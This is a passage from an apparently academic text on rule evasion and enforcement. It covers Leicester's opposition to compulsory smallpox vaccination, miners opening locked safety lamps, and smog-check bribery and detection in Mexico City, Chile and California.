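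Prosecutions rose from 2 in 1869 to 1,154 in 1881, and 61 people went to prison between 1869 and 1884, most of them because they chose prison over paying a fine. On 23 March 1885, opponents from more than fifty towns joined a procession through Leicester. *The Times* reported that more than 5,000 people were then facing summonses and that the court was hearing 45 cases a week. At that rate, the backlog would have taken over two years to clear. Meanwhile, parents were adding new cases almost as fast as the court heard them, since 1,906 children born in 1883 were still unvaccinated in 1884, or about 37 for each week of the year.

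The Royal Commission explained why prosecution made matters worse. Opposition usually began with a family that had seen a child fall ill after vaccination, or knew neighbours who had. Such parents would not give way. A man with some money could pay the fine repeatedly, and a poorer one might let the bailiffs take his furniture or go to prison. Each new summons gave his neighbours another reason to see him as a martyr, and some of them became campaigners too. The fine was meant to deter refusal, but it also turned a private refusal into a public cause, and the sense of unfairness probably reduced the authorities' legitimacy.

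Leicester's opponents of compulsion were also well organised. J. T. Biggs, a sanitary engineer, ran the local Anti-Vaccination League and sat on the Board of Guardians. At the 1882 town council elections, posters urged Liberal voters who opposed vaccination to withhold their votes from their party's candidates, or even to vote Conservative. The year after the procession, voters elected a Board of Guardians with a majority firmly against compulsion. Parents in Leicester therefore refused openly and did not need false certificates.

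### Why local boards would not prosecute

In the inspection models, the inspectorate gains by catching a breach, but a Guardian in a town like Leicester could lose his seat for prosecuting one, because the people he was supposed to prosecute were his voters. Some Guardians also shared their voters' opposition to the law, and in some districts they had won office solely by promising not to enforce it.

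Central government had few ways to make local Boards of Guardians enforce vaccination. When the Guardians of Keighley in Yorkshire refused, the Court of Queen's Bench ordered them to comply and then sent them to prison. They came out on bail, promised not to disobey the Acts while in office, and still did not enforce the law. The Royal Commission considered moving enforcement to county councils or a government department. It feared that opponents might win control of a county council and spread non-enforcement over a larger area, and that people indifferent to vaccination would side with their town against central government.

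The Commission, which was meant to settle the dispute, asked every board in England and Wales whether it was enforcing the law. Of the 620 that replied, 122 were not, and 46 of those said they had stopped prosecuting until the Commission reported.

Prosecution was rare in most places. A return to Parliament counted 11,408 people fined in England and Wales over at least ten years from July 1879, or about 1,100 a year. Leicester alone brought 1,154 prosecutions in 1881. Not every prosecution ended in a fine, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that a few towns accounted for a large part of the national total. Elsewhere, according to the Royal Commission, the possibility of a penalty was usually enough to secure compliance.

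### The opponents' case and the medical evidence

Many opponents objected to compulsion itself and held that parents should decide what a doctor put into a child's body. They also feared for the child's safety, with some reason. Vaccinators commonly passed lymph from one infant's arm to the next, and in 1871 the surgeon Jonathan Hutchinson described two groups of cases in which this had spread syphilis. Calf lymph, which avoided that danger, did not become standard until the 1890s (Porter and Porter, 1988, *The Politics of Prevention*). Poorer families used public vaccination stations, which could be crowded and dirty, with rusty lancets (Indiana University Libraries).

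Some doctors and scientists rejected vaccination altogether. Charles Creighton, a historian of epidemics, believed that smallpox came from the vapours of decaying matter and that cowpox therefore could not prevent it. Edgar Crookshank, a professor of bacteriology, accepted that specific germs cause specific diseases but still thought Jenner's method had failed. Other opponents made weaker arguments. One clergyman published a running list of children who had died at some time after vaccination, and treated the order of events as proof that vaccination had killed them.

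The evidence that vaccination protected children was strong. During the 1881 epidemic, London had about 861,000 vaccinated children under ten and 55,000 unvaccinated. Smallpox killed 125 of the vaccinated children and 782 of the unvaccinated, according to figures reprinted by the Medical Officer of Health for Kensington. The death rates were about 15 per 100,000 and 1,420 per 100,000. Unvaccinated children may have been frailer on average, since doctors postponed vaccination for sick infants, and they may have lived in more crowded homes, but these differences are very unlikely to explain a hundredfold gap.

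In Gloucester, vaccination default ranged from 10 to 85.1 percent between 1885 and 1894, and a severe smallpox epidemic followed in 1895–96. The Medical Officer of Health for Tottenham (1902), who gave these figures, reported 680 cases and 279 deaths among the city's unvaccinated children, against 26 cases and one death among the vaccinated. The difference in cases partly reflects how few Gloucester children were vaccinated. Death rates among those who fell ill avoid this problem, and they were 41 percent for the unvaccinated and 4 percent for the vaccinated. In Middlesbrough, a well-vaccinated town, 29 of 62 unvaccinated patients died, while all 43 vaccinated patients survived.

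The Royal Commission also examined the long decline of smallpox and concluded that vaccination was the main reason for it. Opponents credited better drains and cleaner water, but these should also have reduced deaths from measles, which killed about as many people per head in England and Wales in the 1890s as in the 1850s. The Commission admitted that vaccination's protection faded, and urged parents to have children revaccinated by the age of twelve. Jenner had thought one vaccination lasted for life, so people who pointed to vaccinated adults with smallpox had noticed a real limit to its protection.

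Opponents of vaccination in Leicester also offered an alternative. From 1877 the town moved smallpox patients to hospital quickly, quarantined the people they had lived with and disinfected their homes. In the outbreak of 1892–93, about 9 percent of the other residents caught the disease when the first patient in a household went to hospital, compared with 33 percent when the patient stayed at home. The town had 357 cases and 21 deaths, fewer than many other large towns. The Royal Commission called isolation a powerful tool but would not rely on it alone. The disease was unusually mild in Leicester, even among people too old to be affected by the recent refusals. Most of the town's adults had been vaccinated as children, and the method had not yet been tested in a town with too few immune people to slow the spread.

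### The price of an exemption

The Royal Commission wanted as many children vaccinated as possible and saw punishing parents only as a means to that end. It therefore proposed to exempt parents who sincerely objected and keep the penalty for everyone else. To separate the two groups, it suggested that a parent could either satisfy the local authority that the objection was honest or make a formal declaration before an official. It reasoned that a parent with no real objection would gain nothing by doing this instead of having the child vaccinated.

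The lawful exemption, like the false certificate in the earlier example, is an alternative to the measure itself, and people compare how much trouble each involves. If an exemption takes a morning in court and vaccination takes ten minutes at home, people who merely dislike trouble will choose vaccination. The Commission therefore also proposed home visits, and wanted the law to punish only those who refused the vaccinator when he called.

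The commission's members disagreed about how difficult it should be for parents to refuse vaccination. Two of them, including Hutchinson, wanted every refusing parent to appear before a magistrate and swear to the objection. Four others wanted no compulsion at all. They argued that home visits would deal with most neglect, and that any remaining compulsion would keep causing resentment.

Parliament chose an exemption that was fairly hard to obtain. Under the Act of 1898, a parent had to apply within four months of the birth and convince two magistrates, or one salaried magistrate, that the objection to vaccination was sincere. According to Indiana University Libraries, a new law in 1907 removed the need to convince anyone and required only a declaration. This was close to one of the Commission's original suggestions.

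The argument that exemption rescued the system rests largely on London figures from after 1898. The share of births unaccounted for fell from 33.0 percent in 1898 to 27.7 percent in 1899 and 25.8 percent in 1900. The London County Council included exempted children in these figures, so the fall did not come merely from relabelling objectors. Some parents may have delayed in 1898 in the hope of an exemption, which would exaggerate the improvement. Fear of smallpox may also explain part of the fall, since an epidemic had reached London by September 1901, but the 1899 figure was probably settled before the epidemic began because officials normally closed the return for each year's births thirteen months after the year ended. The 1898 Act also largely followed the Commission's other recommendations, which included home visits and a supply of calf lymph, and these would have reduced quiet default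 without any exemption.

Opponents of the clause could reply that the improvement was small. Even in 1900, London's unaccounted share was almost three times what it had been in 1887. Exemption also failed to win over Leicester, where the Guardians declined to prosecute parents who had not bothered to apply. Ross recounts that when their vaccination officer retired, they did not replace him until a court forced them to. Vaccination later became a minority practice in many places. In 1935, 60.8 percent of babies in Westminster were successfully vaccinated, which the Medical Officer of Health for Westminster (1935) described as one of the highest rates in the country.

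The 1898 exemption probably did more good than harm to vaccination. Default had been rising under the old penalties since the early 1880s, and in London it stopped rising when the exemption was introduced. The 1907 declaration is a more plausible cause of the later decline, because it made refusing about as easy as complying and so removed the test of sincerity on which the Commission's scheme depended. But smallpox was also becoming rarer, and parents who no longer feared it had less reason to vaccinate, whatever the law required. Parliament ended compulsory vaccination in the 1946 Act that created the National Health Service.

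## Locked safety lamps in British coal mines

Officials could use gaps in a public register to find parents who had not had a child vaccinated, but they had no such record of miners who opened their safety lamps. A miner worked in the dark, sometimes more than 500 yards underground, and if he had a key he could relock his lamp before anyone checked it. The stakes were also different, since one exposed flame could kill everyone in the pit.

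### How the lamp worked

Firedamp, the miners' name for methane, seeps out of coal and forms an explosive mixture with air. In 1812 an explosion killed 92 men and boys at Felling colliery near Gateshead, and three years later campaigners from the region asked the chemist Humphry Davy for help. *Sir Humphry Davy and the coal miners of the world* (Thomas, 2015) describes his experiments. Davy found that firedamp ignites only at a high temperature, and that flame will not pass along a narrow enough metal tube because the metal cools the burning gas until it can no longer ignite the gas beyond.

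Fine wire gauze has the same effect, since each hole acts as a very short tube. By the end of 1815 Davy had thought of surrounding the flame with a cylinder of gauze. The coarsest he tried had 625 holes to the square inch. Firedamp could pass through the gauze and burn inside the lamp, sometimes until the wire glowed red, without igniting the gas outside. The engineer George Stephenson developed a similar lamp at about the same time.

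Davy also warned that a current of air moving at six or seven feet per second could blow the flame against the gauze and heat it enough to ignite the gas outside. The early lamps suited still air, so they became less reliable when owners later installed large fans to clear the gas. In 1868, about 60 percent of the safety lamps in British mines were still variants of the Davy, and another 30 percent were of Stephenson's type, according to Murray and Silvestre's *Small-scale technologies and European coal mine safety, 1850–1900*.

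### Why miners opened their lamps

The gauze in a safety lamp blocks light as well as flame. The Engineer's *May 1866 lighting the way for mine safety* reprints a complaint from reporters who had gone down several mines and found the light very poor. After some hours, coal dust clogged the mesh and shut out nearly all the light. Many colliers were paid by the weight of coal they cut, so a man who worked more slowly in bad light earned less. He faced this loss every day, while explosions were rare.

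Poor light was also dangerous. Thomas Burt, a miner who had become MP for Morpeth, told the Commons in 1878 that mines had killed more than 28,000 people since 1851. Explosions caused over 6,000 of these deaths and falls of stone and coal over 11,000, according to Hansard. Burt opposed making safety lamps compulsory in every pit because he thought their poor light would increase the other dangers. A miner who opened his lamp to see the roof was guarding against falls, the more common cause of death, but in a gassy pit he was also risking the lives of everyone around him.

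Lamps also went out, especially in a draught. Murray and Silvestre note that relighting one properly could mean walking up to three miles to a central lamp shop. A miner paid by weight earned nothing during that walk. He could instead open the lamp and relight it on the spot, but there might be gas there.

Employers sometimes sided with the men. Rose Heyworth pit in South Wales adopted locked lamps on the government inspector's recommendation and had no explosions for five years. In 1881 it went back to open lamps, and several small explosions followed, burning one or two men. After a fall of stone killed a man there, an MP asked Harcourt, the Home Secretary, whether the inspector should have enforced locked lamps against the wishes of the workmen, the employers and the inquest jury. According to Hansard, Harcourt backed the inspector, who expected "a terrible explosion" sooner or later.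 The pit's record supports the inspector's view, but it is only one pit, and the figures came from the inspector himself. He gave none for roof falls, which presumably worried the jury.

The Rose Heyworth inspector thought that miners grew so used to danger that they saw no need for precautions until it was too late. Murray and Silvestre quote another inspector who often found men working under unsupported roofs while unused props lay a few yards away. Familiarity with danger could explain this, but pay could explain it equally well, because setting props took time away from cutting coal.

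### What the law required

The Coal Mines Regulation Act of 1872 required managers to hold a certificate of competency, which the authorities could cancel. Under its successor, the *Coal Mines Regulation Act 1887* (Irish Statute Book), candidates for the certificate normally needed five years' practical experience in a mine and had to pass an examination. Every mine with more than 30 people underground had to have a certificated manager, and either the manager or a certificated under-manager had to supervise it in person every day.

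The 1887 Act required locked safety lamps wherever gas was likely to make naked lights dangerous. A "competent person" appointed by the owner, agent or manager had to examine every lamp immediately before it went into the workings and make sure it was in safe working order and securely locked. After that, nobody was allowed to unlock it except at an official lamp station or to fire an explosive charge. The Act barred ordinary miners from carrying matches or any tool for opening the lock. Before each shift, a competent person also had to inspect the workings for gas and sign a report in his own handwriting.

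The lamp check at the start of the shift could confirm that the gauze was whole and the lock fastened, but it could not detect a spare key, a match in a pocket or a gauze that broke an hour later. A second check at the end of the shift would have caught the broken gauze but missed a lamp that a miner had opened, relit and locked again.

The manager's certificate had even less to do with what happened at the coalface. In the 1878 debate, Alexander Macdonald, a miners' leader and MP for Stafford, cited an explosion at the Astley Deep Pit that had killed 54 people. An inspector had blamed an utterly incompetent manager, yet the man held a certificate and, for all Macdonald knew, was still managing a mine. Government inspectors visited too rarely to make up for this. One had told a select committee in 1866 that he went to a mine only when he had information about it. Burt said many inspectors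 still saw no duty to examine a mine unless somebody sent for them or there had been an accident, though he hoped new instructions from the Home Secretary would change this.

### A month's hard labour and a 25-shilling fine

In July 1883 an MP asked Harcourt about two cases before the same magistrates at Whitehaven in Cumberland. Hansard records the facts as the MP gave them, and he relied at least partly on a local newspaper. The magistrates had fined the owner and the manager of a colliery at Harrington 25 shillings each for allowing naked lights in a pit after somebody had seen gas there. Two men had died as a result. The person responsible for the written gas reports could neither read nor write. On a later day, the magistrates sentenced two young miners to a month each in prison with hard labour for unlocking a safety lamp in the Croft Pit at Whitehaven.

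Harcourt replied that he had no power to equalise the punishments. He said the first case involved carelessness and a dispute over whether the danger called for extra precautions, whereas the miners had opened the lamp wilfully.

The courts' usual practice of punishing deliberate acts more heavily than careless ones favoured coal mine owners over miners. A miner who unlocked his lamp could hardly claim he had done it by accident. The owner's duty to provide locked lamps depended on how much gas he expected, so he could argue that he had thought the place safe. The 1887 Act kept the distinction between deliberate and careless acts, allowing up to three months' imprisonment for anyone, owner or miner, who wilfully endangered others. For ordinary breaches, it set maximum fines of £20 for owners and managers and £2 for everyone else.

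Owners and managers were also liable when a miner broke the rules, unless they had taken "all reasonable means" to prevent it by publishing the rules and enforcing them as best they could. An owner could largely meet that test by posting the rules and prosecuting men who broke them, even if he did nothing to improve the lamps.

In terms of the expected-penalty model, owners faced both a small fine and a small chance of paying it. Macdonald said that after some disasters the fines had come to no more than 2s 6d for each man killed. He estimated that more than 200 accidents since 1872 had justified action against a manager's certificate. The authorities had tried to cancel a certificate only twice, and both cases failed. Macdonald was campaigning for stricter enforcement and his estimate may be too high, but even if the true number were a tenth of it, most of those managers would have faced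 no action.

### The explosion at Abram

The explosion at Abram Colliery in December 1881 killed 48 men and boys. According to the Northern Mine Research Society, witnesses at the inquest said that a lamp key hung on a chain at the bottom of the shaft, so any miner whose lamp had gone out after the morning check could unlock it, relight it and lock it again. He was supposed to show it to the hooker-on, who loaded the cage, before going back to work. Several colliers swore that they did this, but several others swore that they went straight back because the hooker-on was busy.

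The officials may have broken the rule as well. A collier testified that two men had picked up an unlocked lamp belonging to Cronshaw, the underlooker, who supervised the work underground. He also said that on the Friday before the explosion, Cronshaw and Livesley, one of the firemen responsible for the morning lamp check, had come to his working place with the tops off their lamps. Cronshaw and Livesley both died in the explosion, so they could not respond to the testimony.

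The jury found "great laxity of discipline" in relighting and relocking the lamps. It recommended that miners get the key only through a fireman or another appointed person. But it did not blame an open lamp for the explosion, because it thought there was too little evidence of what had ignited the gas.

A. Young, a lawyer who attended the inquest for the Treasury, thought a properly locked lamp had caused the explosion. Searchers had found the body of a boy with a locked Davy lamp at the spot where the experts believed the explosion began. Young argued that the pit's strong ventilation had blown the flame against the gauze, as Humphry Davy had warned it could, and that with less air the explosion would very probably not have happened. If he was right, the explosion could have killed the men even if they had all obeyed the locking rule. The Davy was the usual lamp in the district, and the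 owners knew it was not entirely safe, since they had been writing to the inspector about it shortly before the explosion.

George Roby, a Wigan radical, rejected the official account in an 1883 pamphlet. He accused the owners, lawyers and inspectors of covering up negligence, and pointed to colliers who had complained of gas and poor air in the days before the explosion and whose superiors had ordered them to keep working. He also said that miners were afraid to speak unless they were prepared to leave the district. If so, the inquest probably heard too little about the ventilation. It may also have heard too little about miners opening their lamps, because anyone who admitted doing so could have gone to prison.

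The colliery's safety rules are a clear case of decoupling. They hung at the pithead, as the law required, but most of the colliers who gave evidence were illiterate, and nobody had tried to explain the rules to them. Young also found that the rules were a standard form for the district, with no special provision for Abram, and that they left the use of locked lamps to the manager.

### Did the lamp make mining more deadly?

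Some writers claim that the safety lamp led to more accidents. Grace's Guide, a reference work on British industrial history, states that accidents increased because the lamp encouraged work in mines that had closed for safety reasons. Knowledge (XXG), an online encyclopaedia, states that a parliamentary select committee of 1835 found an increase.

The best evidence against the claim comes from the north-eastern coalfield, where miners first used the lamp. In *Safety Underground*, James (2015) reports that miners' deaths there per million tons of coal rose steeply before 1815 and fell just as steeply afterwards. The rate then kept falling gradually, except in 1844, when an explosion at Haswell colliery killed 95 men and boys. James agrees, however, that the lamp let owners work deeper seams with more firedamp.

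Deaths per ton can fall while total deaths rise, as Macdonald's national figures for a later period illustrate. In 1850 British mines produced about 50 million tons of coal and about 1,000 people died. In 1877 they produced almost 134 million tons and up to 1,200 died. Deaths had risen by as much as a fifth, while deaths per million tons had fallen from 20 to about 9. The same could have happened as the industry grew after 1815. Deaths per ton may also overstate the lamp's benefit, because if each miner digs more coal a year, the rate per ton can fall while his yearly risk stays the same.

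If total deaths did rise, gassier seams are only one possible reason. The industry was also growing, which put more men underground. The lamp's gauze rusted easily in damp mines, and a hole in it made the lamp useless as protection. Some miners worked by candlelight and carried a Davy only to test for gas, but did not always notice its warning in time. The fall in the death rate may not be due entirely to the lamp either, since mine managers were also improving ventilation. The lamp probably made any given seam safer and led owners to use part of that gain to mine coal that had been too dangerous to reach. Men in those seams depended on the lamp completely, so opening the lamp there was riskier than using a candle had been in the shallow pits of earlier generations.

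### Locks, igniters and electric lamps

Better lamps were part of the solution. The Mueseler lamp, which Belgium made compulsory in 1851, gave about twice as much light as a Davy and could withstand a slight breeze, but it was heavier and went out when tilted. The Engineer complained in 1866 that British colliery owners had given inventors little encouragement. A Royal Commission that sat from 1879 to 1886 examined more than 200 lamps and stressed how insecure the old Davy and Stephenson types were, according to the Science Museum Group's *Safety lamp*. The 1887 Act required lamps that miners could safely carry against the normal air current of the pit. Most lamps made after 1882 had a metal bonnet around the gauze, as the Pitt Rivers Museum notes. These changes dealt with the danger Young had identified at Abram, and a brighter lamp gave miners less reason to open it.

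Locks improved too. Anyone who opened a lamp sealed with a lead rivet had to cut or damage the lead, so lamp-room staff could see whether it had been opened at any point in the shift. A magnetic lock made the lamp hard to open, because a spring held a pin in place until somebody applied a strong magnet to the base (first4magnets, *Using Magnets To Release A Miners' Safety Lamp Magnetic Lock*). Such locks were already in use by 1894, when Wolf patented an improved version (*Miners Safety-Lamp*).

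Even with a stronger lock, a miner had a long walk whenever his lamp went out. The 1887 Act allowed lamp stations underground, except in the stale air leaving the workings, where gas was likely to collect. The Wolf lamp had an internal igniter that could relight it 50 times without anyone opening it, according to 911 Metallurgist's *Electric Miner's Lamp*, so a miner could relight it faster with the igniter than by breaking the rule and opening the lamp.

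Deaths from explosions in British mines fell to almost nothing during the 1890s, but it is uncertain how much the new locks and igniters contributed. Murray and Silvestre credit better lamps, ventilation and explosives. They doubt that the 1872 Act or its inspectors made much difference, since the large fall came two decades later. The historian Oliver MacDonagh had credited inspection. Murray and Silvestre's statistical test found that more fans were associated with fewer explosion deaths in France and Germany, so it does not isolate the effect of lamps in Britain. Explosion deaths also do not show how often miners opened their lamps, because most open lamps were never exposed to an explosive mixture.

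The pit at Senghenydd in South Wales, where a disaster killed 439 men and boys in October 1913, had strict control of lamps. Staff locked them with lead rivets at the surface, firemen examined them again underground, and a miner whose lamp went out had to take it to a cabin where an authorised man relit it. According to the Northern Mine Research Society's account of the inquiry, the management was less careful about its own duties, and none of its faults depended on a miner opening his lamp. The lamps had a type of glass that the government had not approved. Bare signalling wires sparked whenever somebody used them to ring a bell. Coal dust, which can explode, lay on the roof and sides of the roads, and the owners had missed an extended deadline for installing equipment to reverse the air current.

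Sealed electric lamps, which became practical in the early twentieth century, had no flame, so miners no longer had reason to open them to relight them or get more light, though they could still smuggle in matches to smoke. But electric lamps gave no warning of methane, which changes the shape and colour of a flame. Adams notes in *Humphry Davy and the Murder Lamp* that pit deputies, the officials responsible for safety underground, therefore kept carrying flame lamps to detect gas long after everyone else had switched to electric light.

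## Vehicle emissions tests in Mexico City and Chile

In a car exhaust test, a machine measures the gases and a computer stores each reading. This leaves a much fuller record than exists for nineteenth-century mines, where nobody recorded what a miner did with his lamp after the morning check. In many countries, owners must regularly take their cars to a licensed centre for this test, often called a smog check, and may drive only with a certificate that the car passed. Private firms run most of the centres, and drivers choose which one to pay. Drivers want the certificate, but the cleaner air mostly benefits other people.

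Mexico City has required smog checks twice a year since 1990. *Environmental Regulations and Corruption* (Oliva 2012) describes the rules as they stood in 2003. Owners had two months to pass the test at any centre in their state. Staff then pasted a sticker on the windscreen so that police could spot a car without one. Fines ranged from US$79 to $325. A test cost $16, every second retest was free, and owners could retest as often as they liked. The Federal District, the core of the city, had 80 centres, all but three of them private.

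In 2002, newspaper reporters took a car with excessive emissions to seven randomly selected test centres, and six sold them a certificate for a "tip" of $5 to $40. The centres had safeguards that seemed to make cheating difficult. Readings went straight from the exhaust to the computer, and technicians could not type them in or see them before the certificate was printed. Officials inspected the centres without warning, and cameras filmed the work.

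### Donor cars

Technicians typed in each car's registration details by hand, which made cheating possible. According to mechanics and press reports, a technician bribed to pass a dirty car would test a clean car twice and enter the second reading under the dirty car's number plate. The clean car, called the donor car, usually belonged to another customer.

Oliva saw that this trick would leave a pattern in the records. Two readings from the same car resemble each other more than readings from two different cars. If one donor car supplies several tests in a row, each reading will look like the one before it, even though the records list different vehicles. For each centre, she estimated an equation of this form:

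reading = γ × previous reading in the same lane + effects of the car, the time and the lane

The value of γ should be zero at an honest centre and positive at one that uses donor cars. Oliva tested four gases together and found significant evidence of cheating at 63 of the 80 centres. She used a 5 percent threshold, so the test would have flagged about four centres by chance if all had been honest.

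Similar readings can have innocent causes. A badly calibrated machine could distort every reading in its lane in the same way, and a company might bring in several vehicles with the same maintenance history. Oliva adjusted for each machine's usual readings and included readings from neighbouring lanes, because vehicles that arrived together would normally spread across lanes.

Two further checks support her interpretation. The resemblance was strongest between tests less than five minutes apart, as expected if the technician did not have to swap cars. At the suspicious centres, a car's model year predicted its recorded emissions less well, which suggests that many readings came from a different car. Air temperature, which affects whichever car is on the machine, did not lose predictive power in the same way. A run of similar cars from one company would not explain this difference.

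The method still misses some cheating. For example, if a technician used his own car as the donor for a single customer, no earlier reading would match. The method can also identify only centres, not the drivers who paid.

### Bribe, retest or repair

To estimate how many owners paid bribes, Oliva modelled each visit as a choice between taking a fair test, paying a bribe to pass for certain, and putting off the test at the risk of a fine. She used the centres with the least sign of cheating to estimate each car's chance of passing honestly, then checked whether more cars passed at other centres than those estimates predicted.

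Overall, 78.6 percent of tests ended in a pass, compared with 75.9 percent at the centres with little cheating. If cheats always pass and everyone else passes at the lower rate, about 11 percent of tests were fraudulent. The full model gave a slightly lower figure than this rough calculation. In the published paper, Oliva (2015) reports that 9.6 percent of owners paid about US$20 to get round the rule. In the 2012 version, Oliva applied this estimate to older cars and treated it as a minimum. Owners of dirty cars may have avoided the honest centres, which would make the honest pass rate look too high and the estimate of cheating too low.

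The 2012 estimates also indicate who gained from bribing. The bribe was 193 pesos, and each visit cost the owner between 106 and 151 pesos' worth of time. Suppose the time cost is 130 pesos and the car has a 30 percent chance of passing. An owner who takes a fair test has a 70 percent chance of having to return, spend another 130 pesos' worth of time and probably pay the bribe anyway. The expected cost of failing is therefore 0.7 × 323 = 226 pesos, which is more than the 193-peso bribe, so he does better to bribe at once. With a 75 percent chance of passing, the expected cost is at most 0.25 × 323 = 81 pesos, so he does better to take a fair test. Oliva's model adds random differences between owners, so the real division is less sharp. Unlike the false certificate in the earlier example, the bribe appealed only to a minority, because most cars could pass without it.

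Few owners seem to have repaired their cars after failing a test. About 80 percent of retests took place on the same day as the failure, which left little time for repairs. Oliva calculated that at most 2 percent of owners who retested had made any. Emissions vary from one test to the next, so a dirty car may pass on a second attempt without being repaired. In Phoenix, Arizona, cars that had failed once and then passed had a 32 percent chance of failing again if retested immediately.

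This helps explain why ending bribery alone would achieve little. Oliva extended her model to let owners repair the car before the first test, then raised the price of a bribe until nobody paid it. In this simulation, fewer than 1 percent of owners chose repair, and most took a greater risk of failing. When she also charged for every retest and more than doubled the minimum fine, about 4 percent chose repair.

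The published paper predicts that ending cheating and making retests more expensive would cut emissions by 3,708 tons, at a high cost to owners. The 2012 version estimated that cost at $3.7 million and the health benefits at $1.5 million. But $2.2 million of the cost was fees paid to the centres, which are a transfer rather than a loss to society. The 2012 version also assumed a much smaller cut in emissions, so the policy's benefits may compare better with its costs than those figures suggest.

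### When a second station opens

Mexico City's centres competed for the same drivers, but Oliva could not establish from the data how they would have behaved without competition. Chile offers better evidence because its government decides how many firms may operate in each town. It awards each concession, usually for ten years, to the qualified bidder that offers the lowest inspection fee. Stations may not repair cars, sell parts or advertise. Most light vehicles need a combined smog and safety check every year, and drivers can go to any station.

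*Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) uses data from over 15 million inspections of vehicles at least ten years old. Between 2015 and 2024, Chile's government let additional firms into 13 markets outside Santiago at different times. The study tracked pass rates at the existing stations from two years before each opening to three years after, and compared them with pass rates in 49 markets that gained no competitor.

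After a competitor arrived, the chance of passing the whole inspection at an existing station rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The smog and safety pass rates each rose by about 5 points. The smog pass rate went from about 90 to 95 percent, so stations rejected about five cars in every 100 instead of ten, and half of the cars they would previously have turned away got a certificate.

Stations began passing more cars about six months before a competitor opened, possibly to build a reputation for being lenient. Most of the change came with the first competitor. That would explain why earlier studies in California and New York found hardly any effect of competition, since drivers there already had many stations to choose from. When Barahona and colleagues compared stations within Santiago in a similar way, they found no clear effect either.

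Two stations that share the same pool of drivers can both become lax, even though both would earn more if they stayed honest. In a hypothetical example based on the study's model, an inspection brings in $20, and passing bad cars costs a station $4 per inspection in expected penalties. Two honest stations each get half the drivers and earn $10 per car in town. If one becomes lax and attracts two-thirds of the drivers, it earns $10.67 and the honest one earns $6.67. The honest station can then raise its earnings to $8 by becoming lax too. Both now earn $8 instead of $10, but neither gains by returning to honesty alone. If expected penalties were $6, neither station would gain by changing alone, whether both were honest or both were lax. A town's only station would lose no drivers by being strict, so cheating would only cost it money.

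### Could the cars have improved?

A higher pass rate could also mean that the cars were cleaner. To rule this out, Barahona and colleagues used number plates to compare results for the same vehicle at the same station before and after the competitor arrived, adjusting for the car's age and national changes over time. They counted only first inspections, so cars repaired after failing could not raise the pass rate. The increase was similar for drivers who stayed with their old station and those who later switched, so it does not appear to come from drivers of dirty cars moving to the new station.

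Changes at the stations, such as equipment wearing out, are harder to rule out. The study handled this by letting each station's pass rate follow its own steady trend. Without those trends, the estimated effect was smaller and less certain. The exact size of the effect is therefore in some doubt, especially since only 13 markets gained a competitor.

Inspections also became 26 percent shorter, a drop of about six and a half minutes on average. Better service may explain some of the drop, but quicker inspections would also be less careful. Government agents made unannounced visits to each station about once a week, and the ministry rotated the agents regularly to stop them becoming too friendly with staff. But the agents had trouble seeing whether a technician was manipulating a test, and if both stations in a town were lax, neither station's pass rate stood out.

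Air monitors provide independent but weaker evidence. Fine-particle pollution rose by about 20 percent around the time a competitor arrived, but the estimate was imprecise and fell towards zero after two years. An increase that large is also hard to believe, because vehicles are only one source of particles and, by the study's calculation, lax testing has raised their emissions by 31.3 percent in Santiago and 18.6 percent elsewhere. The researchers found no effect on road accidents, perhaps because drivers have their own reasons to fix bad brakes.

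Barahona and colleagues recommend giving each market to a single firm, which would still have to compete for the concession. Ireland, Portugal and Spain already have such arrangements. If the government wants several firms in a town, it could assign each driver to one of them, as officials in the next case assigned auditors to factories. Drivers would then have less reason to look for an easy station, though some would have to travel farther.

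Even the lax tests seem to be worth having. The study estimates that without any smog checks, vehicle emissions in Santiago would be 55.5 percent higher than if a single honest firm did the testing, compared with 31.3 percent higher now. The present system achieves a little under half of the possible reduction there, and about three-fifths in the rest of the country. These estimates assume that single-firm markets report honestly and that every rejected car is properly repaired. In markets with one station, rejection one year made a car 10 percentage points more likely to pass the next, which is some evidence that repairs last.

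### Whether repairs clean the air in California

California has required smog checks every two years since 1984. Private garages can both test and repair cars, and the state directs some high-polluting vehicles to specially certified stations. In 2008, officials tested cars at the roadside and compared the results with the official records. Of the older cars that had passed within the previous year, 19 percent failed. About half of all cars that failed at the roadside had also failed their first official test and then passed a retest, supposedly after repairs. Some technicians may have faked the retest, and some repairs may have lasted only long enough for the car to get its certificate.

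Sanders and Sandler (2017), in *Technology and the Effectiveness of Regulatory Programs Over Time*, tested whether these repairs improved the air. They compared pollution in the same county on days that followed different numbers of retests, assuming that the exact timing of a repair is unrelated to the weather or traffic. For every 1,000 retests of cars from 1985 or earlier, carbon monoxide fell by 26 parts per billion and nitrogen oxides by 1.9, about 7 percent of the normal variation in each. Retests of newer cars made almost no difference.

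Retests of older cars reduced pollution if they took place at high-quality stations but had no effect at low-quality ones, as one would expect if those stations passed cars without proper repairs. Sanders and Sandler used records from before the state announced its new quality scores, so stations could not yet have changed their behaviour to score well.

For newer cars, better engines seem a more likely explanation than fraud, since even good stations produced little benefit. The method misses repairs that owners make before the first test to pass it, so it may understate what the programme achieves. Sanders and Sandler estimated that the programme's benefits still exceeded its costs in 2009 but were shrinking as old cars left the road.

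### Volkswagen and tests on the road

California's newer rules also require stations to test modern cars through the onboard computer instead of the exhaust pipe. Mexico City adopted a similar method in 2016, after officials failed to stop inspectors from switching cars and results, according to NDTV's *Mexico Adopts New Computer-Based Smog Checks* (2016). About two-thirds of the cars in the capital were new enough to have such a computer. Older cars still took the exhaust test, which was monitored centrally to prevent manipulation, according to AFP's *Mexico cracks down on capital's car pollution* (2016).

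An onboard check makes some kinds of bribery harder, but it relies on equipment that the manufacturer designed. A manufacturer can defeat certification before an owner visits a test centre, as Volkswagen did with its diesel cars. The cars passed the EPA's tests but emitted far more than the legal limit in ordinary driving, because they behaved differently under test. Measurements on the road exposed the difference, which repeating the official test would not have done. *Regulating Untaxable Externalities*, by Jacobsen, Sallee and colleagues, reports that the scandal led to $22 billion in payments, the largest car settlement in American history.

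Standards for new cars still worked well overall. Jacobsen and colleagues found that new American vehicles emitted over 99 percent less air pollution per mile than those of the 1960s, and that the standards had caused at least half of the decline.

Roadside tests can catch cheating by both manufacturers and technicians because they measure emissions outside the official test. But roadside infrared sensors make large errors on individual cars, so they are better suited to finding a suspicious model or test centre, where the errors average out over many cars, than to fining one driver.

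## Pollution auditors in Gujarat, paid by the firms they audit

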